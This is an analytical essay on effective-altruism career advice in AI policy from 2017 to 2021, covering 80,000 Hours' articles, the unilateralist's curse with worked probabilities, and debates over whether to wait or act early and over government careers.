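80,000 Hours' first safeguard is to reject an option that might do great harm if others would not, and choose the best of the rest. Often the most promising options are also the most dangerous, and then a person has to rely on six other safeguards. They should look at the situation from several points of view instead of pursuing one goal aggressively. They should give weight to people who disagree, learn the field under supervision (usually for one to three years), behave honestly and cooperatively, and take on only what they are competent to do. Finally, they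 should avoid steps that are hard to reverse, such as rapid hiring or a media campaign that gives many people their first impression of a subject.

These warnings don't rule out advocacy. 80,000 Hours says that a student running a few university events needs little vetting, while someone pressing for a major change in government policy needs a lot. It is hard to tell how much weight to give the warnings, because the article illustrates them with anecdotes, none from AI policy, and doesn't estimate how often such accidents happen. Semmelweis is also an awkward example for a cautionary article, because he was right and people died when the medical establishment was too slow to accept a new idea. Better manners might have helped him, but keeping quiet would not have helped the patients.

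### The unilateralist's curse

The most precise part of the case for caution came from a philosophy paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). It considers situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want only what is best for everyone. If each follows their own judgement, the action will happen too often. For example, many landowners could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Only one, Thomas Austin, had to decide that a few could do little harm, and the rabbits he released ruined large areas of farmland.

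The idea comes from auctions. If bidders' guesses about an item's value are right on average, the winner is probably someone who guessed too high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that winners tend to overlook the evidence that everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less. In the same way, a person about to do something that all their colleagues have decided against has probably overestimated its value. Random error is enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or optimistic by nature.

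To put this in figures, let *V* be the true value of a project, negative if it does harm. Each of *N* people forms an estimate of *V* that includes a random error, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. A person wrongly approves a harmful project when their error is greater than −*V*, so the probability that at least one person approves is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose that ten people are each considering a public campaign whose true value is −1, and that their errors in estimating it are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person has an 84.1% chance of correctly judging the campaign harmful. The chance that all ten do so is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%. If one person's approval is enough, the campaign goes ahead about 82% of the time. With four people, it would go ahead about 50% of the time.

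The result depends heavily on the rule the ten people follow. The table gives the chance that the campaign goes ahead under each of five rules, first if its true value is −1 and then if it is +1.

| Rule | True value −1 | True value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who approves may go ahead | 82% | almost 100% |
| At least six of the ten must approve | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten must approve | almost 0% | 18% |
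| Anyone may go ahead, but only if their own estimate is above +1 | 21% | 99.9% |
| Anyone who approves may go ahead unless three or more put the value below −1 | 5% | 99.9% |

A majority vote does very well in both cases. Unanimity stops nearly every bad project, but it also stops a good one 82% of the time, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and their examples include the veto in the United Nations Security Council. People who worry about the curse can therefore create the reverse problem if they let any single objection block a project.

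80,000 Hours isn't quite consistent about which rule to follow. Its explanation of the curse advises against acting alone when *most* of the field would disagree, but its safeguards include a stricter test, which advises against going ahead if a *significant minority* expects significant harm. The last row of the table shows one way to put numbers on that test, counting three people in ten as a significant minority and an estimate below −1 as significant harm. This version blocks very few good projects, but only because mild doubts don't count. If three people could block the campaign by estimating its value below zero, they would stop a good one about 20% of the time. The article insists on this distinction and tells readers not to worry much about colleagues who merely find a project unexciting.

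These figures overstate how well voting works, because they assume that everyone's errors are independent. People in AI strategy in 2018 read the same few documents and talked to each other constantly. A vote would not have corrected a mistake if they all shared it.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which says that people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block something alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by pooling what they know, although they may still disagree, and whether to share the information may be the very thing in dispute. They can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone, by asking what the project would be worth if they were its keenest supporter. In their model, where true values are as spread out as errors, each person in a group of two should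 act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1.

In the remaining method, people keep their own opinions but let the group decide, through the law, an existing custom or a vote. Almost any rule works if everyone obeys it. For example, letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though the paper describes this rule as unlikely to be adopted.

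Bostrom and colleagues raised a historical objection to their own argument, that much progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession and argues that acting alone has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues had two answers to the objection. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who failed. And if earlier societies were far too deferential, the curse may have pushed them towards the right amount of independence. It could then have done good in the past and still be a problem in a field that already rewards originality. Both answers are possible, but neither shows whether AI policy was too deferential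 or already rewarded originality.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers the same problem for people who learn from what others do. Someone who sees that nine colleagues could have acted and didn't has good reason to think again. A commenter objected that this is a form of the principle of conformity. The author largely agreed and added that the post was not meant as a rebuttal.

In AI policy, one person acting alone can publish a dangerous idea, give the press its first impression of the field, or perhaps persuade a government that it is in a race. But to pass a law, an advocate in Washington has to win over majorities in both houses of Congress and usually the president, any of whom can stop a bill. A single pessimist blocking a good bill may then be a greater danger than a single optimist forcing through a bad one. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument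 against a careless publicity campaign than against drafting a bill and showing it to people.

The principle also restrains only the people who follow it. Suppose that three of the ten people in the example have never heard of it, and the other seven hold back completely. The harmful campaign still goes ahead about 40% of the time. 80,000 Hours wrote that cautious readers, who needed the advice least, would be the most likely to take it seriously. Dalton and Vollmer (2018) raised a related worry in a talk at a London conference for effective altruists. They had noticed that people easily reduce any discussion of the subject to one of two messages, that doing projects is good or that it is bad and nobody should do them.

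80,000 Hours tells people to check their plans with informed members of the field. In 2018 these were a small group who, by Flynn's account, already widely agreed that it was too early for proposals. People who favoured early action were less likely to be in the group, so its disapproval was weaker evidence against a plan than it seemed.

### What waiting costs

A commenter who claimed an inside view of the policy world wrote a long reply to *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, agreeing with most of the post but wanting people to question the consensus on waiting. China had released a national AI strategy a few months before, Vladimir Putin had just spoken about AI's strategic importance, and think tanks in Washington were hiring. The commenter argued that policy was coming whether or not AI strategists helped to write it. If they stayed out, less careful people would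 write it and gain the reputation and contacts that make someone influential later.

Flynn's lock-in argument also counts against waiting. If early laws are hard to reverse, then so is a bad law that somebody else passes. Lock-in raises the stakes of acting early but doesn't settle whether to do it. That depends on how quickly the research is improving, how soon others will act, and whether one's own rough proposal is better than theirs. Flynn discussed the first at length and said little about the other two. His position is strongest when nobody else is about to legislate and a mistake would be permanent, and weakest when a bill is already moving through the legislature and the choice is between a hasty amendment and none.

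The same commenter saw advantages in acting early. The first people to explain AI to politicians could present it as a question of safety before others presented it as one of military advantage. Publishing a proposal, even a flawed one, would attract critics who improved it, and small, reversible mistakes made early might prevent large ones later. Another commenter thought that some opportunities might last only one to five years, and that trying things and learning from the results might be better than waiting for clarity. These are good arguments for modest, reversible steps. They are less convincing about first impressions, which Flynn and 80,000 Hours had reason to fear because an advocate who frames AI badly can't easily try again.

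Career-building also has drawbacks. Someone who entered AI policy in October 2018 and followed the older advice to spend five years learning would have led a first risky project in October 2023, the month President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI. That person would have had experience just when it was useful, but would have taken no part in the earlier debates. 80,000 Hours allows for emergencies. It says that lack of expertise was a reason for caution during COVID-19, but that it would still have been wrong for everyone without expertise to do nothing.

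Flynn's argument is weakest on when the wait should end. His condition, "until the overall strategic picture is clear", doesn't specify a date, what finding would count as clarity, or who would announce it. One commenter doubted that the picture would ever be clear enough. If each person decides alone when to act, the most impatient will move first, which is the unilateralist's curse again, but if everyone has to agree, the most cautious person can keep the rest waiting indefinitely.

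The restraint that Bostrom and colleagues held up as a model had a planned end. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could meet and settle the safety questions. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the research. Flynn's readers had no such meeting to wait for, and three years after he wrote the post, one of them asked in the comments whether the disentangling had made any progress.

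## The 2019 article on careers in the US government

Carrick Flynn had urged people to aim for positions of influence in the US federal government, but said little about how to reach them. Niel Bowerman addressed this in January 2019 in "The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy", now online as 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019). EA Newsletter (2019) called it the organisation's most in-depth article to date. Bowerman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people asked him surprisingly often why the US government mattered so much for the long-term effects of AI, and how to get into a career there.

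The version now online was revised in July 2023, so some of its details may be newer than the 2019 argument. 80,000 Hours posted the original summary on the Effective Altruism Forum when it announced the article, along with a list of the people it had consulted. It spoke with three senior government officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several people who had advised the government from universities and nonprofits, research scientists at AI companies, and experts at foundations.

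Bowerman's own policy experience was in climate change. According to 80,000 Hours' *Niel Bowerman*, he had a doctorate in climate physics from Oxford, had served on Barack Obama's energy and environment policy team, and had advised the office of the president of the Maldives on climate science. Wiblin writes in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* that Bowerman also co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and was assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute. Bowerman became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in 2024.

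In 2019 he was 80,000 Hours' in-house specialist on AI policy careers. The announcement invited US citizens to get in touch so that he could help them enter the field, which made the article partly an advertisement for his coaching. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours described this specialist advice as an experiment. It expected the advice to produce plan changes rated 10 or higher at least as effectively as its general coaching, but had only preliminary data.

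### Four reasons to work in government

Bowerman starts from the race that Brundage had feared, in which AI developers skimp on safety to get ahead. A government can make such a race worse or prevent it. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect the US government to get involved. Governments usually step in when a technology changes society quickly, and the US military has long relied on having better technology than its rivals. The government also has tools that no company has, such as taxes, regulation, antitrust law and the power to make firms put its contracts first. 80,000 Hours concedes that AI companies have far more technical expertise than the military.

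The second reason is that individual officials can achieve a lot. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed could describe a large success of their own. Some had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, some had saved hundreds of millions, and others had moved billions to uses they thought better. More often, they believed they had done good by stopping an unintentionally harmful policy. Elected politicians have to be generalists, so they rely on specialists both in choosing priorities and in carrying them out.

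80,000 Hours could not check these stories and took them only as evidence that officials *feel* influential. The groups it lists in its sample also don't include people who tried government and left in frustration, which further weakens the evidence. Tom Kalil, who spent 16 years in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, gave a more concrete account in a podcast interview the same year. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he thought gridlock in Congress led people to underestimate how much the executive branch does on its own every day. He got lines into the president's speeches by finding out who was writing the speech and asking that person to add them. But Kalil was unusually good at this, and 80,000 Hours notes that not everyone in such a job works out how to get things done.

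The third reason is a shortage of skills. Senior people in government and at AI companies told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to hire anyone with experience of AI, and speakers complained about the government's lack of expertise at every conference on national security and technology that its staff attended. Much of this demand was probably for machine-learning engineers, and there is less evidence of demand for people who worry about catastrophic risks. But 80,000 Hours could say that few people were already working on those risks. The 2019 edition, in an extract on Giving Compass, reports little sign that governments were engaging with "more speculative, long-term risks".

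Finally, government was a good career even for someone who never worked on AI. An official could work on preventing pandemics or a war between great powers, or could leave with management skills and a respected employer on their CV. This reason supports the others because it limits what a reader loses if a career in AI policy doesn't work out. But 80,000 Hours also lists the breadth of government work as a drawback. Senior officials have to know about many subjects, so an ambitious newcomer will probably spend most of their time on things unrelated to AI, and some of the skills they learn will be of little use elsewhere.

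### How much money an official oversees

To give a rough idea of an official's influence, 80,000 Hours divided the government's discretionary spending (the part that Congress sets each year) by the number of people at various levels of seniority. One of these levels, the Senior Executive Service (SES), is the top rank of the career civil service. Its members work just below the political appointees, who are chosen by the president, the vice president or agency heads.

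The current text gives discretionary spending as $1.2 trillion, but its results match a figure of $1.7 trillion. According to a footnote, spending had risen to that level in 2022, after the article first came out. Someone evidently updated the article's table but not the sentence above it. The table below shows the calculations for both figures.

| Group | Number of people | Per person, from $1.2 trillion | Per person, from $1.7 trillion |
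|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $520,000 | $740,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $3.2 million | $4.6 million |
| SES members and political appointees | 12,000 | $100 million | $142 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $300 million | $425 million |

80,000 Hours admits that this involves "substantial double-counting". The last row divides the entire budget among 4,000 appointees, leaving nothing for the other 2.3 million employees, yet the first row divides the same money again. In reality, superiors limit what each person can do, and managers delegate. 80,000 Hours guesses that the method greatly exaggerates the influence of junior staff and understates that of senior staff. The second guess can be true only of particular people near the top, because the calculation already assigns the whole budget to the appointees,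 so their average cannot be higher.

A bigger problem is that overseeing money is different from deciding how to spend it. Congress attaches purposes to most of what it approves, and anyone else in the post would spend the money too. If a member of the SES who oversees $142 million could redirect 1% of it, they would redirect $1.4 million a year. That is still a lot compared with what most people could donate, which was the comparison 80,000 Hours had in mind. It argued that people compete harder for high salaries than for influence over public budgets, so a government job should give someone influence over more money than earning to give would.

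The table shows that senior officials matter in general, which few people doubted. None of this has much to do with AI, as 80,000 Hours partly acknowledges. Many of the actions it hoped officials would take, such as negotiating an agreement that stops a race, would cost very little money.

### The odds of reaching a senior post

80,000 Hours estimated that someone who joins the civil service in Washington will spend, on average, 6% of their career in the SES. It calls the model behind this "very simplistic" and gives no inputs except the assumption that only Washington employees are promoted. In a workforce of stable size, the average share of a career spent at a rank equals that rank's share of all posts. The article puts the SES at about 7,000 posts, and 7,000 is 1.9% of the 370,000 Washington employees. The share would be 6% if there were about 117,000 employees, so perhaps the model included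 only some of those in Washington.

The chance of *ever* joining the SES is higher than the average share of a career spent in it, since nobody spends a whole career there. If people who join stay for 10 years of a 40-year career, a 6% share implies that 24% of entrants reach the SES at some point, and a 1.9% share implies about 8%. 80,000 Hours concluded only that its average reader's chance was above 6%.

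It then used a rounder figure to estimate how many people the field could absorb. It thought that at least 20 senior offices would probably have a say over advanced AI, and wanted each to have someone senior who understood the subject. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role,

20 posts ÷ 0.10 = 200 entrants

The figure in the claim that there was room for "hundreds of people" comes from this article. 80,000 Hours also wanted dozens or perhaps hundreds of academics to study AI policy, as there were for nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

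The 10% is a reasonable guess, since it lies between the two figures calculated above, but the division ignores how long people hold senior posts. If those who succeed hold one for a quarter of their career, 200 entrants will fill only about five of the 20 posts at a time, and filling all 20 would take about 800. They would also need to work in the right offices, and according to a footnote in the article, very few of the 4,000 political appointments are at all relevant to AI. On the other hand, people who plan their careers around AI should do better than chance at finding those offices, and the posts matter most in the years when important decisions are made.

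So the estimate is good enough to show that a few dozen newcomers would not have crowded the field in 2019, but not that the two-hundredth entrant would be as useful as the first. 80,000 Hours made the same point, adding that the path might stop being a top recommendation if enough people took it, but that this was a long way off.

### Why most entrants would achieve little

The original summary describes government work on AI as a "high-risk, high-reward career option". 80,000 Hours now spells out the risk by saying that the median entrant will have little social impact. For someone to have a large effect, several things have to go right:

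- The person is in the right place at the right time.
- They foresee which actions will help.
- They have the right expertise, which is hard to predict in advance.
- AI turns out to have very large benefits or dangers.
- The problem of coordinating its developers is solvable, but not so easily that others would have solved it anyway.
- There are moments when decisions have lasting effects.

Being in the right place may be the hardest of these to plan for. Agencies fight over who controls a new subject, promotion is slow, and elections disrupt careers. In 2017, Brundage had answered that people could change jobs. 80,000 Hours suggested becoming someone whose advice officials seek wherever the decision is made. Although the field was better understood by November 2025, the article's successor, *The US AI policy landscape*, still warned readers that it was hard to predict when and where the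 key decisions would happen, and offered five heuristics for choosing a workplace.

The last condition depends on what political scientists call critical junctures, which are points at which a choice sets events on a course that is hard to leave. One might be a brief chance to set up international oversight of AI, or a war that grows out of competition over it. But such moments may not exist, and even if they do, people may not recognise them or be able to change their outcome. The article's example is the industrial revolution, which looks like a turning point in hindsight, but a clever person living through it would probably have struggled to make it go better.

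80,000 Hours thought that critical junctures were most plausible if artificial general intelligence arrived suddenly or unexpectedly, so it suggested that readers might concentrate on those scenarios. But in 80,000 Hours' interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, recorded a week or two after the article appeared, Brundage said he saw growing evidence that AI would advance gradually. He called the distinction between short-term and long-term AI policy "super overblown", blamed himself for helping to spread it in his 2017 guide, and thought that the same people and policies mattered for both. Gradual progress would give a young official more time to reach a useful post, but it would also mean fewer of the critical junctures that were supposed to make the post valuable.

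International agreement was another doubtful condition. After three decades of talks on climate change, global carbon emissions were still rising. The Montreal Protocol had sharply cut the gases that damage the ozone layer, but those gases were cheaper to replace than carbon fuels. Agreement on AI might be easier than on climate change because it would need fewer parties, or harder because the leader in a race has so much to gain.

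### Does expected value justify the bet?

80,000 Hours recommended the path anyway because of its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A small chance of preventing an enormous disaster can be worth more than a good chance of doing something modest. The reasoning is valid if the probabilities and values are roughly right, but the article contains no estimate of either.

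The gap matters because small changes in the guesses make a large difference when the guesses are multiplied. If each of the six conditions in the list has a 50% chance and they are independent, all six hold 1 time in 64. If each has a 30% chance, all six hold about 1 time in 1,400. Neither set of guesses is absurd, but the expected value is more than 20 times greater with the first. Someone with the right expertise is also more likely to foresee what will help, so the conditions are not independent, and the joint probability is higher than multiplication implies.

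A second difficulty is harm. A proper calculation subtracts the expected damage:

expected value = (chance of a large benefit × its size) − (chance of serious harm × its size)

80,000 Hours recognised that influence over AI policy gives people "many opportunities to do substantial harm", and that it can be hard to tell whether a given government action will help. It did not know how much better than a typical talented official someone concerned for the long term would decide. If a new entrant is about as likely to push the wrong way as the right way, and the effects are equally large, the expected benefit and harm cancel out, however high the stakes. The recommendation therefore relies on entrants having better than even odds of being right. Interviewees said they did most of their good by blocking bad policies. This is the most persuasive evidence for those odds, because a plainly bad policy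 is easier to recognise than a good one.

The odds also differ between a single career and the whole group of people who follow the advice. If 200 people each have an independent 1% chance of a large success, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, so a movement can accept odds that would put off an individual. But some of the conditions for success are shared. Suppose there is a 50% chance that critical junctures never occur, and each person has a 2% chance of success if they do. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 49%. Sending more people makes it more likely that someone is in the right office, but it doesn't reduce the risk that AI policy is the wrong field to choose.

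People who shared 80,000 Hours' concerns disagreed about this bet. In *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, Ngo describes a public debate in Berkeley in which he was optimistic about sending people into AI policy and strategy and Ben Pace was pessimistic. They could not identify why they disagreed at the event, but later traced it to broader differences over where impact comes from. Ngo expected AI systems less capable than humans to cause shocks such as mass unemployment or large security breaches, after which governments would panic and turn to advisers. On that view, a person needs to be an obvious choice when the panic starts but doesn't have to predict which committee will matter.

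For most readers, the fourth reason for going into government was probably a stronger justification than the enormous stakes. A government career can do some good even if AI never becomes relevant to it. 80,000 Hours nevertheless advised against a government career for anyone who would lose motivation because their impact would probably be very small.

### Seven ways in

The article presents a political appointment as the ultimate goal, because appointees have the most influence over policy. Presidents often choose appointees from industry, universities and think tanks, whereas most members of the Senior Executive Service (SES) have worked their way up inside the government. An SES post is influential in itself and can lead to an appointment. Serving in one party's administration can rule appointees out of the other's, and 80,000 Hours advises people to think carefully before declaring a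 political allegiance.

It ranks seven ways to start, in an order it calls "highly uncertain":

1. Take a job in policy or machine-learning research at a leading AI company, which 80,000 Hours generally preferred to a similarly senior job in Washington.
2. Win a fellowship that comes with a government post.
3. Do a postgraduate degree that allows research on policy for advanced AI.
4. Join a think tank.
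5. Work in Congress, first as an intern or a junior aide and later on the staff of a relevant committee.
6. Get a prestigious master's or law degree and then enter the civil service.
7. Become a contractor for one of the government's advanced research agencies, such as DARPA in the Department of Defense, whose programme managers often control more than $10 million a year.

At least part of this list dates back to 2019. On the podcast, Bowerman recommended the Presidential Management Fellowship for people with a master's degree, American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowships for those with scientific doctorates, and TechCongress for people with a few years' experience at large technology companies. Michelle Hutchinson, who ran 80,000 Hours' advising, warned that such posts were hard to get and that people should expect to submit many applications.

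80,000 Hours advises against starting in an entry-level executive branch job or joining the armed forces. It is very hard to rise from an entry-level job, and a graduate degree lets people begin higher up. People who join the armed forces have to compete for promotion through many ranks and spend their first years on work unrelated to AI, although officers who have already served may find their experience valuable.

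None of the seven routes leads to an advocacy organisation, though the current text mentions such organisations as places where people in policy may work at some point. The 2019 article gave advocacy little more emphasis than Brundage's guide had. But it gave practitioners a detailed plan, where Brundage had told them to build career capital and stay flexible.

The plan was for Americans, and the 2019 summary warned readers of other nationalities that some of the best long-term posts would not be open to them. When a reader of the 80,000 Hours announcement asked about the European Union, the reply was that policy work there could be very valuable, but that few if any of the top AI companies were based in the EU apart from DeepMind, which would soon be outside it because of Brexit. The reply suggested that British citizens might do better to work on British policy.

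### Credentials, mentors and conduct

People in Washington constantly have to judge strangers quickly, so they rely on conventional credentials. 80,000 Hours favoured law degrees from Yale or Harvard, master's degrees from the top six policy schools, and machine-learning degrees from the top ten computer science departments. It had no data on how much these degrees improve someone's chance of joining the Senior Executive Service (SES), so it relied on received wisdom in Washington. One interviewee described officials meeting a Yale law graduate and joking awkwardly that the graduate would probably be their boss one day.

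80,000 Hours estimated that graduates of the Harvard and Yale law schools who tried to win a seat in Congress had between a 1 in 8 and a 1 in 12 chance, and that congressional staffers had perhaps a 1 in 40 chance. These odds don't measure how much the degree itself contributes, because Yale admits people who are already ambitious and well connected, and some of them would have done well with a degree from elsewhere.

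Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was a partial counterexample. He had a degree in creative writing and had taught himself about AI as a journalist. He told 80,000 Hours that a good title, an impressive degree or a think tank affiliation helps when meeting officials, but that he had met many of them because they read Import AI, his weekly newsletter. He encouraged others to start newsletters on narrower subjects. Bowerman and Hutchinson liked the idea. Bowerman knew of no good AI policy newsletter for readers in Washington, but warned that producing one would take about a day a week. Hutchinson suggested starting with a single blog post. Writing about AI policy cost less than a law degree and let people find out whether they were good at explaining AI before they moved to Washington.

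Officials also told 80,000 Hours that a newcomer should find a mentor who is rising quickly and might become the most senior official in their field, earn that person's trust, and become indispensable to them. The officials thought that doing this well could increase a person's impact faster than almost any other strategy, especially with a lucky choice of mentor. Luck matters because someone who ties their career to a political appointee may lose their influence at the next election.

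The advice to attach oneself to a rising official is slightly at odds with 80,000 Hours' guidance on conduct, which tells readers to be thoughtful and honest, to avoid "scheming of any sort", and to act out of concern for the long-term future, not loyalty to a group. The two are compatible only if one would also work for that official without the prospect of advancement. 80,000 Hours also warns that an official known to belong to effective altruism can damage the reputation of others in the movement. It says officials need to remember where they learned each piece of confidential information and who may hear it, and recommends practising this early. It adds that they should take care that the government's involvement doesn't itself speed up a race.

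Government work has considerable personal drawbacks. Government pays much less than private companies, and people who want to rise quickly often work up to 80 hours a week. They have to wear a suit, meet strict deadlines, and sometimes carry out policies they disagree with. Many national security posts require a clearance, which can be harder to get for people who have recently used drugs, hold dual citizenship or have many close foreign friends. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to keep ten years of records of their addresses and foreign travel.

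### Jack Clark's criticism

Clark and Brundage both helped with the article, according to its acknowledgements. They had joined OpenAI by the time they discussed the article on the podcast, on the day the company announced GPT-2, a language model whose full version it withheld for fear of misuse. Brundage agreed that a government career might have very high expected value but could also be "a disaster and a huge waste of time", and he wanted people to consider their timing and comparative advantage.

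Clark thought the article paid too little attention to defence and intelligence, where the government was certain to use AI and where many AI researchers' worries were concentrated. Defence and intelligence agencies had neglected technology for years and were determined to catch up, which gave people inside them a chance to argue for safety and coordination. Clark wanted more people to do this work even when it conflicted with their personal values.

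Earlier in the conversation, Clark had explained his reasoning more fully. If AI researchers treated the armed forces as an adversary and refused to talk to them, officers building swarms of autonomous drones for the South China Sea might ignore the researchers' ideas about safety. He acknowledged that talking to the military could leak sensitive information. Another danger, which Brundage had raised in 2017, was that governments would come to see AI as a matter of national security and race harder. Clark's proposal makes most sense if they were going to see it that way anyway, which he seems to have assumed by 2019.

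He surprised Wiblin by saying that he would mostly encourage someone choosing between OpenAI and the US government to pick the government. He said OpenAI's staff already broadly agreed on the big decisions, while the government knew little about AI and had no settled view. He thought hundreds more informed people there would have a dramatic effect. As Clark noted, the advice went against OpenAI's interest as an employer, though it was less clearly against its interest as a company. He also said AI organisations wanted officials who needed less explained to them.

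In a discussion recorded after the interview, Bowerman accepted both points. He said that much of American AI policy would be settled in national security and that he was excited to see people specialise in it. In Britain, he said, the Ministry of Defence had less money and power, so someone might do better in the Cabinet Office or the Government Office for Science. He also agreed that more people should go into government, where elections leave officials little room to think about the long term. Hutchinson added that government had far more jobs than the few nonprofits working on AI. She said 80,000 Hours may have seemed less enthusiastic about government jobs because a government is harder to map than a small organisation.

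The current edition names AI in the military and intelligence agencies among the areas most worth working on, and lists two intelligence agencies and four Department of Defense offices as possible employers. Some of this may have been in the article before Clark criticised it.

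## The 2021 career profile and the first lists of policy ideas

By late 2021, 80,000 Hours also had a short profile of the whole field, covering research as well as government. Benjamin Todd posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (Todd, 2021) on 9 November, with a link to the page on 80,000 Hours' own site. That is the earliest firm date for the profile. One sentence mentions a vacancy "as of December 2021", so somebody edited the text after November. Some passages are probably older than the post, because the profile describes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019, as new. The recommendation to work in the field is certainly older, since 80,000 Hours had earlier put "AI policy and strategy" first among ten priority paths, in a list that it seems to have linked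 to in its review of 2018.

80,000 Hours wanted people to work on three problems: sharing the benefits of powerful AI widely, keeping AI from worsening military competition, and getting developers to cooperate on safety. It considered this work as important as technical safety research and more neglected. There were perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers, but only "a handful" of people worked on strategy or took a long-term view of policy. If "a handful" meant ten people, one newcomer would have added 10% to their effort, while one more technical researcher would have added 2% to 5%. Under 80,000 Hours' framework, that favours policy only if the extra effort would make progress, which the organisation did not try to estimate.

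### Learning before proposing

80,000 Hours told readers to spend their first few years learning about the issues and how government works, meeting key people and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It said this was because AI policy is deeply complicated and people can easily make things worse by accident, for example through the unilateralist's curse.

The 2021 advice is based less on the lack of proposals, Brundage's reason in 2017, and more on newcomers' inexperience, which a few years of work can fix. This makes it easier to follow than Flynn's advice to wait until the strategic picture is clear, because readers can tell roughly when they have waited long enough. But 80,000 Hours also wrote that nobody had formalised the key questions, and it still wanted people to do what Flynn had called disentanglement research. Someone could therefore gain the experience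 and still find that the field had no proposals ready.

80,000 Hours also wanted only cautious people to enter the field. They had to be convinced that long-term AI safety was important. They also needed excellent judgement and a willingness to work with others, because they would be making controversial decisions under great uncertainty. 80,000 Hours admitted that this was hard to assess, and suggested that readers see how well they worked with people already in the field. This is a reasonable test of cooperation but a weaker test of judgement, because a small group may get on best with people who share its mistakes.

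The profile gives two examples of people on this path. Helen Toner worked in consulting, then did research at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, moved to Beijing to learn about AI in China, and was recruited to help build the Georgetown think tank. Ben Garfinkel, who had commented on Flynn's draft in 2017, studied physics, mathematics and philosophy, became a researcher, and by 2021 was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both spent years learning before they led anything, but neither career shows what typically happens to people who enter the field.

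### Thirty research places, hundreds of policy posts

Research was open to very few readers. 80,000 Hours wrote that, until shortly before, it had been very hard to become a researcher in the field without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people. Some organisations had begun to hire research assistants, analysts and fellows, but mentors and vacancies were scarce, and 80,000 Hours expected competition to remain fierce. Research posts typically required the ability to get into one of the top ten graduate schools in a relevant subject.

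Anyone who could not get a research job could keep building expertise until the field was larger, or turn to policy positions, "which could absorb hundreds of people". That figure is similar to the 2019 article's rough estimate for the US government. A reader who believed both numbers would conclude that most newcomers belonged in government. A wrong choice would also set them back fairly little, because many of the first steps built career capital that was useful in other areas of policy, in operations or in earning to give.

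The list of recommended organisations had the same slant. Of its 11 entries, three were parts of the US government (Congress, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense) and a fourth offered fellowships in federal agencies. The others were research bodies, think tanks and two AI companies. None was primarily an advocacy group. People without US citizenship had fewer options, although 80,000 Hours mentioned think tanks in Britain (the Centre for Long-Term Resilience) and China.

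80,000 Hours ranked machine learning first among subjects for graduate study. It also recommended law, international relations for future researchers, and strategic studies for people who wanted to put policy into practice.

But government having jobs for hundreds of people did not mean that they would have had useful work to do on advanced AI in 2021, and officials could not put policies into practice until somebody had chosen them. The research side has grown since then. 80,000 Hours' current page on the subject, *AI policy and strategy research*, adds the RAND Corporation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Epoch AI, among others.

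### Few goals worth backing in 2021

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, struggled to find policy goals he trusted. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he wrote that, feasibility aside, he was often unsure whether achieving a goal would be good or bad, which he called "sign uncertainty". *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later account of the foundation's work by Berger and Oehlsen, quotes one of his examples: tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

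Sign uncertainty makes a goal much less attractive even when the odds are favourable. If a policy has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if the good were certain.

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2021), had given effective altruists a fuller account in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* on 16 July 2021, four months before Todd posted the profile. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field and found "very little consensus" about which would do more good than harm. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps because there were more veterans and so more opinions.

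Two other shortages made this worse. He estimated that only a few thousand people prioritized the long-term future, and few of them had the skills for AI governance. He could have paid other researchers to work out which goals were worth pursuing, but he found it hard to define projects that would be useful if done by people who didn't share his concerns.

There were exceptions, as there had been for Flynn. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund research and advocacy for a few goals, including some kinds of technical safety research and greater awareness of how hard it is to be sure a complex AI system is safe. For everything else, Muehlhauser's advice was much like 80,000 Hours'. He suggested that people build credibility over many years of dedicated service so they could help put good ideas into practice once somebody identified them. He referred readers to two 80,000 Hours articles on AI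 policy, without endorsing everything in them.

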